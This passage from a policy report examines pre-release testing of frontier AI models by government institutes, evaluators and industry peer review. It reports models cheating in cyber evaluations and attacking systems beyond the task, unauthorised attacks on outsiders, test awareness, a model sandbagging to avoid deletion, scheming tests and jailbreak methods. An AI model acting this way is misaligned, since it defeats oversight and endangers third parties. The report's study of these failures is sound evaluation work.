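The two kinds of influence can still combine, as they did when Sacks phoned the president in May. If CAISI's leaders answer to the White House, a company that cannot persuade the testers can complain to the White House instead. Political pressure becomes a form of capture when it regularly helps companies in this way, while using it to punish a company is a different kind of abuse.

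### Comparing the candidates

| Tester | Expertise | Independence | Access to secrets | Speed | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Strongest in cyber | No need of developers' money; part of the executive branch | Very high | Not public | Low; the benchmark is classified |
| CAISI | Broad, with a small staff | No need of developers' money; exposed to the White House | Can test in classified settings | Limited by staff | Answers to Congress; publication restricted since June 2026 |
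| AISI | Broad, with the larger staff | Depends on ministers and on developers' goodwill | High within Britain | Results within days in one case | Publishes some findings |
| Federally funded research centres | Established in cyber and defence work | No need of developers' money; depend on government sponsors | High | An extra step in the process | Mostly through the sponsor |
| METR and similar evaluators | Strong in AI research | METR takes no money from frontier developers; personal ties | Whatever a developer or government shares | Depends on access | Can publish if the terms allow it |
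| Accounting and consulting firms | Better on procedures than on dangerous capabilities | The client usually pays | Varies; some do defence work | Can add staff quickly | Reports often go only to the client |

How quickly an agency can test a model depends heavily on early access. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced it in April 2026. According to IFP, the American agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks after release, so even a very able staff there could not have matched AISI's speed.

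Staff numbers matter more if testing becomes compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model, but the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to keep up, developers could release models without a completed evaluation. The proposal also assumed a new market of private assessors. The institute suggested that, with about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. That is plausible, because someone would have to license private assessors and arrange checks on their work before they could start. A private market makes more sense if the number of developers grows.

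The NSA could become somewhat more accountable without revealing its tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* cites as a precedent export controls on hardware, for which the government publishes simple measures such as processor speed.

The United States would probably do best to divide the work. The NSA can design the classified cyber tasks, and a research centre independent of the NSA can run them. CAISI can handle biology, chemistry and most of the rest, with outside evaluators repeating a sample of its tests. To do this, CAISI would need to grow considerably and regain the freedom to publish. At the end of September 2026, its careers page listed all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time".

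## What a short test before release can show

Government testers usually have only days or weeks with a new model before it goes on sale. How much they learn depends on how well they have prepared and how closely their version matches the one customers will get. AISI's test of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network, published on 1 December 2026, shows how such a test works and where it falls short.

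### One test from start to finish

A test begins when the developer gives the testers a version of the model. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before launching it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI tested the model without its cyber safeguards and cautioned in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results therefore do not describe what the public version will do.

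Next, the testers choose tasks. Many early evaluations treated models like chatbots, as OpenAI noted in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). AISI instead used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack without human help. This range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weakness in some earlier ranges for models to find, but not in this one. It spent five months building the range with input from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on defending computer networks. Five months is about five times the longest review window under the American order, so testers who start writing tasks when a model arrives will often finish too late.

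The next step is elicitation, which includes deciding how many tokens the model may use. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it allowed 1 million weighted tokens on two benchmarks and 500,000 on a third, according to NIST. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

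GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 that finished. (An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth.) Software can record whether a model reached its target, but people still have to check how it got there. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes several kinds of cheating that AISI found in its cyber evaluations. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. In one evaluation, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems.

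AISI used a second AI model to flag suspicious runs in that study. Its staff also read transcripts by hand before AISI publishes any capability result. Asking the tested model about its behavior can't replace these checks, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The checks are slow, and AISI warned that pressure on outside evaluators to move quickly may make them difficult to do properly. Cheating had already seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

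A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving Zero Energy was about $168, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Comparisons with people are harder. Some news coverage contrasted the newer model's fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months that AISI's staff had needed, but Thesis9 pointed out that the staff had spent those months building the test, not solving it. A fair comparison would need human attackers working on the same network.

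Finally, the testers report to the developer. OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra after AISI's test with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for anyone seeking broader access. In its safety report of 17 November, the company had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its safety framework, and AISI's results support that rating. The public saw AISI's findings two weeks after OpenAI's report.

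### What a score leaves out

AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Finding the upper limit of a model's abilities is much harder. METR (2026) tried to do so in June by running Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed, and METR could not set an upper bound because it had too few hard tasks ready to use. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and pursue poorly chosen measures of success.

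When time is short, testers also depend more on the developer. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran only a few tests for its assessment. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, and using the company's data was sensible in the time available. But the assessment was only partly independent, and METR would have had trouble noticing if Anthropic had left something out.

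A model's success in a simulation can also exaggerate the real-world danger. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching for intruders, so AISI could not tell whether the models would have escaped detection. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI plans separate tests of breaking in and of moving around inside the network. The results may therefore overstate the risk to a well-defended company, even if they understate what the models can do in general.

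Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an older AISI range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. A later version completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That gap is not conclusive, because two equally able versions would produce one at least as large in the newer version's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts, so the improvement was probably real.

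Developers may still be changing a model after the testers have finished with it. METR (2026) based its summary about Claude Mythos 5.2 on observations from 23 September of an early snapshot, and published it 47 days later, on 9 November. Briefly repeating the most important tests on the final version would catch large changes, but the developer has to leave time for this.

### Rare behaviour in small samples

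Tests of what a model tends to do can also miss rare dangerous behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

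If a model doesn't misbehave in 60 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its misbehavior rate is about 3/60, or 5%. A model that misbehaved in 5% of attempts would still have a nearly 5% chance of passing the test.

Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without misbehavior. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 per attempt, so that many would cost about $5 million. Even the model's quickest run took more than five hours. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, the model would misbehave about 100 times a day if customers gave it a million similar tasks daily.

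Small samples are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Twelve successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy put the true success rate between about 78% and 100%, by the exact formula. That range is wide, but a defender would worry about any rate within it.

The formula also assumes that the test resembles real use and that attempts are independent of one another. Sixty attempts at the same task provide little evidence about performance on a different task. NIST AI 800-3, a document on the statistics of evaluations, argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results. Doing so would at least make such assumptions visible.

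Testers can improve their chances of seeing misbehaviour by looking for situations that make it more likely. AISI found one by accident in July 2026, in the test where Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations. AISI had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. The model took unauthorised actions affecting outsiders in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the true rate was about 21%, as in those runs, there would have been roughly a one-in-ten chance that a test of ten runs included no such actions. With internet access off, the model could not have reached anyone outside, however many runs AISI did.

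The incident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and it resumed most of its work around the end of September, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access and started monitoring tests as they ran. These precautions were clearly necessary, but they make the tests less like the conditions in which an attacker would use the model.

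### Models that recognise a test

Simulations are safer, but a model may recognise them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who relied on that disclosure would have missed most cases. By December 2026, AISI had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

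A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as usual, and Anthropic trains its models to behave consistently either way. But the company's own audits give some reason for concern. Investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and a judge model scored how far awareness of a test had shaped its behavior. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that this awareness was linked to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimates how these choices changed, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because the 43% could include many harmless differences or a few serious ones. Researchers could better estimate the effect by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and running the same tests again.

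Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem if the model does its best, but it may deliberately underperform. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and excuse bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when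 the model suspects a simulation. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence in that case, since the model may be behaving well only because of the test.

### What governments have found

The joint British and American tests of late 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because both models tested are long out of date. The clearest trend in results published since is in hacking. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. By December, two models had solved a much better defended network with no planted attack route.

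| Model | AISI range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI was struck that the two Astra models got in by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, rather than only applying known techniques. It had not seen this before in its ranges. It has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year. Still, AISI could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the table shows a large advance but not its size.

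Small differences between models' scores mean less. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of its expert-level challenges and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to gentic.news. But Blockport reports 73% for Mythos Preview, which would put it ahead. The figures probably come from different sets of challenges or different settings. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4%, far enough behind GPT-5.5 to suggest that GPT-5.5 really was better at these tasks.

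AISI's findings on safeguards are more encouraging. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That delay would probably stop casual users, but it would do less to stop a skilled group that could spend a day on the problem and then share the method.

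*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports an AISI test with a different design. Before the model's release, AISI asked it only to complete a cyber evaluation, and it also carried out attacks that AISI had not authorised. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real attack could happen, and AISI turned off the filters that normally block such activity. The most useful result is that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its rate of attacks may be different in real use, where the filters are on and the environment is real.

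The recent American results concern Chinese models that were already public. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but fell behind them on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did worst. It could still have chosen a set that suited American models, although there is no sign that it did. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months.

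### Whether findings change releases

A test can be useful without delaying a launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results. Defenders can act on such a warning whatever OpenAI does with its model.

The UK government also says that companies work with AISI to strengthen their safeguards in response to its findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, provides evidence of how often companies respond to outside tests. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They found 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in the reports and classified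 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had made public, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a limit on access. The company also had to attribute the response explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

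These figures count only public responses, so a company that quietly fixed a flaw would be among the 86%. OpenAI's tighter safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra would count as a response to AISI only if the company explicitly linked them to AISI's findings. Companies have innocent reasons for silence, such as not wanting to draw attention to a weakness. The figures also combine academics' reports with government tests, and a government institute that tests a model before release may have more influence in private than a university group that publishes a paper afterwards. The study shows that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company acted on a serious finding, not that companies ignore 86% of them. That lack of visibility is a serious weakness in a voluntary system.

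OpenAI's own tests had a much more visible effect in September 2026, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a planned release is expensive, so this is good evidence that internal tests can override commercial pressure.

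By contrast, AISI's finding on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks did not stop that model's release. The two cases are not strictly comparable, because GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse and AISI had switched off filters that OpenAI could rely on in normal use. But OpenAI had also built its own tests into its decisions. OpenAI says it used a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra, so a bad result could hold up the model before even its staff used it. A bad result on AISI's test could not block the model in this way. OpenAI could still have overruled its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, and a competitor with the same results might have released the model.

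## How AI companies review each other's models

The people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra for OpenAI had the skills, the computing power and full access to the model. Few other organisations employ people who could do the same work, and several of those that do are OpenAI's competitors. Industry peer review would use these competitors as outside testers.

Peer review among AI companies could take three forms. In mutual testing, companies run their own tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Companies could also set up a standards body, which would decide how models should be tested and might also run the tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one. Or companies could lend experts to a government scheme to help officials judge models, including competitors' models.

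| Form | Who does the reviewing | Who can publish the findings | Stage reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual testing | A competitor's own staff | Each company, about the other | One completed exchange, on released models |
| Industry standards body | The body's staff, or testers it approves | Not settled | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Company experts in a government scheme | Competitors' employees, working under officials | The government | Proposed in outline |

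### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published what each had found in the other's models, an exercise that Anthropic called a pilot. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Customers could already use all six models, so this was not a pre-release test.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude models through Anthropic's public API for developers. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models that would have blocked test questions, which gave the testers slightly more access than ordinary customers have. OpenAI's researchers could also read the Claude models' written reasoning and quoted parts of it.

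OpenAI first tested whether the models put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. In one test, the instructions contained a secret password and a simulated user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models did best when a user's request conflicted with the instructions, but OpenAI had written the test conversations to exploit weaknesses in its own models, so Claude had an advantage.

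The jailbreak tests used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, for a total of roughly 1,200 prompts. The models that reason before answering resisted most of them, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. The most effective disguise against Claude was putting the question in the past tense, such as asking how people used to promote racism.

The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on these tests. A program had graded the answers, but OpenAI's researchers checked a large selection by hand and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. They published this correction even though it made OpenAI's models look less impressive. This is fairly good evidence that a competitor's staff can review a model honestly, although these researchers knew that Anthropic was about to publish its own findings about OpenAI.

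The tests for invented facts are harder to interpret. Without access to the web, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often, so they gave more correct answers and more false ones. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. If one answers 30 questions out of 100 and the other answers 90, the first gives 15 correct and 15 false answers, and the second gives 45 of each. Which model looks safer depends on how much a refusal counts against it, and in peer review a competitor may decide that.

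OpenAI also tested for scheming, such as lying to a supervisor or secretly sabotaging a task. It designed 13 simulated situations with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and ran each one 100 times. In one, a model gets a powerful tool only after promising not to use it, then finds that breaking the promise would produce a much better result. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Even if a model never schemed in 100 runs of a situation, its true rate of scheming there could be as high as about 3%.

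Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models produced the more worrying results. Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, and o3 was the most robust, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. They gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist scenarios, according to a summary in Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The Claude models were more cautious but, like OpenAI's models, they regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed users' delusions.

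OpenAI replied that these findings broadly matched problems it was already working on, and that GPT-5 had improved. It had released GPT-5 earlier that August, so by the time the findings came out, OpenAI's flagship was a model Anthropic had not tested.

Both companies warned against reading too much into the results. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, which were difficult to make fairly because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. It had also developed nearly all the scheming tests against its own smaller models. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) noted that Anthropic's tests were not meant to recreate real-world use.

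Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew the special access it had given OpenAI, in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the exchange, according to Briefly. Even so, a company that relies on a competitor's goodwill for access can lose that access over an unrelated dispute.

### Calls for another round

The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exchange. The closest successor is *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026), by a team that included researchers from Anthropic and AISI. It describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as autonomous agents. But this was one-way testing, which a company can do on any released model without asking its competitors to test anything in return.

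In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that AI developers test each other's models before release. He named four American companies (Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic) and three or four leading Chinese ones, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). With Musk's own company, that makes eight or nine. If each tested one new model from every other, a single round would take 56 or 72 reviews.

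Governments would probably also object. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from two models that were already on sale. The department seems very unlikely to let American companies send unreleased models to competitors in China.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

Sending each model to one shared body would require far fewer reviews. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body on 14 July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. Critics dispute how well FINRA has performed.

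In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body funded mostly by AI companies, with a board that would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would voluntarily hand it over for up to 30 days before release.

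The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other serious dangers, as well as signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get round its safeguards. The body would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. Hassabis expected the body to consult the leading companies when developing its early tests. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not tune their models to pass.

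Once the body had shown that its tests worked, a frontier model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Voluntary peer review would then become a licensing system, run by a body that the licensed companies largely fund. Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough to become mandatory.

His plan is broader than the White House framework, which also has a 30-day voluntary review. It would include biological risks from the start and could apply to open and foreign models. It would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fell below the threshold.

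Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, and that his talks with the administration had been "very positive" (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Musk praised it more cautiously. Even David Sacks, whose phone call had helped delay the executive order in May, thought it better than direct government regulation.

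These supporters disagreed about the government's role. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that, like the aviation regulator, could block a release from its first day, while Altman favoured an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026)). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads a safety research organisation, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily, but told Kahn's readers that the plan "absolutely" needed a precise route to mandatory rules, along with independent audits. He is right to press this point, because companies content with voluntary review have little reason to say it is ready to become mandatory.

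### From a supervised body to a private one

For a while the government seemed likely to adopt the idea. Kahn cited a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version under SEC oversight and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Former AI officials from the NSA and NIST helped write a response, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy).

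The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

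OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already talking when Amodei publicly called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Amodei also wanted companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether developers were keeping their safety commitments. This access would reveal more than a pre-release test, because evaluators could see how staff use a model before customers receive it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

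Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Its standards would cover pre-release tests, safety incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce them, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

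SAFA may not test any models itself. 李 reports that the working group was still debating this. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to those resources, but the group had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If SAFA only writes standards, the companies will review each other indirectly, by deciding what someone else should look for. They would still have a lot of influence, because testers may never check for a danger that the standards leave out.

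The names under discussion suggest that the companies want people with standing in both parties. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

The plan now overlaps with the White House accord of 29 September on audits and internal controls. Under the accord, a committee of each company's board will read the auditors' reports. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", and of an overseer he would choose after consulting the industry. It is unclear whether SAFA would answer to the ten-person committee or the overseer.

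Another problem is that the companies will probably choose their auditors before SAFA, the body that is supposed to certify those auditors, exists. The companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December and to agree on standards for their controls in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). SAFA had apparently not launched by early December.

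SAFA's three founders also disagree on what should come next. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares their policy papers. Google wants an industry-funded body under government supervision, and developers would certify their own models to it before releasing one that is much more capable. OpenAI wants to build up CAISI as the government's main tester but does not say whether it should be able to stop a release. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to stop one. SAFA is probably the most that all three could accept without waiting for the federal government to act, and each may treat it as temporary.

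### Objections from companies outside the group

Some competitors object to the three largest developers writing the rules. As an example, Pielemeier and colleagues cite a blog post by Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, about who gets to define the rules for AI. According to 李, people in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and keep some companies, especially open-source developers, out of the discussion about standards.

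This objection is partly about cost. If taking part costs $5 million a year in staff time and computing, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but 5% for one that takes in $100 million. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare most small companies, but not one that had just built its first frontier model.

The other part is harder to answer with an exemption. Hassabis wrote that being designated a frontier developer "would carry significant prestige". A bank choosing between two suppliers might therefore prefer the one whose model had passed review, even if the other's model was too weak to need review. The companies that set the threshold would also decide who could advertise that distinction. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety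 laws that would not shield leading companies from competition.

Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to join SAFA's first round of assessments, though its standards might cover them later. Giving them seats on the board, as Hassabis suggested for open-source developers, would partly answer the objection. But Meta might not want a seat, since its chief executive opposed the idea in the first place.

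### Company experts inside a government scheme

Zuckerberg prefers to work with the government directly. In his essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, he rejected review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, he proposed instead that companies give the government models that are still being trained, along with technical staff.

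This would solve the problem of timing by giving officials months with a model instead of days. Whether it would be peer review depends on what the staff do. If Meta's engineers only help officials understand Meta's model, they are providing information, not reviewing. If they also help judge a model from OpenAI, the government is using one competitor to assess another. The summary of Zuckerberg's proposal doesn't make clear which he meant. The governments that discussed secondments at Bletchley in 2023 also left this open.

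The administration has treated company ties as a source of undue influence. It replaced Collin Burns as its choice to lead CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Kahn, although its hostility to that company also played a part. It would therefore be awkward for the administration to accept reviewers who still work for a competitor of the company under review.

李 describes Paul Christiano as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and an adviser to CAISI, and lists him as a possible scientific adviser to SAFA. If he holds the first two positions at the same time, a director of the foundation is advising the body that tests OpenAI's competitors. That does not mean he gives bad advice. He is named for all three roles because few people know as much about the subject.

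### The case for using competitors

The shortage of qualified testers is the best reason to consider peer review. AISI's highest salaries are a small fraction of what AI companies offer, and CAISI has only a few dozen staff. The companies also own the computing power that large tests require. Hassabis argued that a testing body would need substantial funding to attract world-class staff and run large-scale tests. The industry is the most obvious source of that funding.

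Competitors can also find weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss. A company tends to test for the failures it has already seen, and its models improve on those tests over time. In the 2025 exchange, for example, OpenAI asked models to act as a mathematics tutor who must not give away the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. Sonnet 4 usually resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a request on behalf of a blind student, but it often gave the answer when told that the rules had changed. OpenAI's o3 had roughly the opposite weaknesses. A team that had studied only one of these models could easily have overlooked the other's weaknesses.

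Anthropic argued that companies should compare their evaluation work because no single team can explore every idea for an evaluation (VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*). OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests in areas that OpenAI would not normally have examined, including whistleblowing and a category called "Bizarre Behavior". It found the exchange fairly easy to run but thought standard testing software would make the next one easier. It said CAISI and AISI were well placed to help with that.

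Companies share some of the cost when a competitor's model causes a disaster, because the public and legislators may blame the whole industry. Suppose a disaster would lead to restrictions that cost each of five developers $10 billion. A careful review of one company's model that reduced the probability of disaster by one percentage point would be worth $100 million to each developer, or $500 million to the five together.

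A single competitor would pay $20 million for that review. If it cost $200 million, no competitor would pay for it alone, even though the five together would gain far more than that. Split equally, it would cost each of them $40 million. This is a good argument for a shared body over exchanges between pairs of companies, but it assumes that a disaster at one company would hurt them all. If customers would instead move from the company at fault to its competitors, those competitors would have much less reason to prevent the disaster.

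### The problem of competition law

American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and anyone harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times the damage. Companies that review each other's models before release risk breaking this law, because they would learn each other's secrets and could delay each other's products.

Suppose company A gives its new model to company B 30 days before launch. B learns the launch date and the model's strengths and weaknesses. B can then bring forward its own release if the model is impressive, or keep its prices up and postpone an expensive improvement if it is disappointing. Customers lose in the second case, because competition works partly by keeping companies uncertain about what their competitors will do next. The 2025 exchange largely avoided this problem by using models that were already on sale,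 but this meant the reviewers could not warn anyone before release.

Delay is harder to police, because a reviewer at B who asks for one more test may have found something worrying or may want to delay A by another week, and the request looks the same either way. The US Supreme Court dealt with a comparable case in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society published the safety code for boilers, and an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on one of the committees that interpreted it. He helped draft an inquiry that led to an official letter implying that a newcomer's device was unsafe, and his company used the letter to discourage the newcomer's customers. The court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing. A body such as SAFA could likewise be held liable for what one company's reviewer did in its name.

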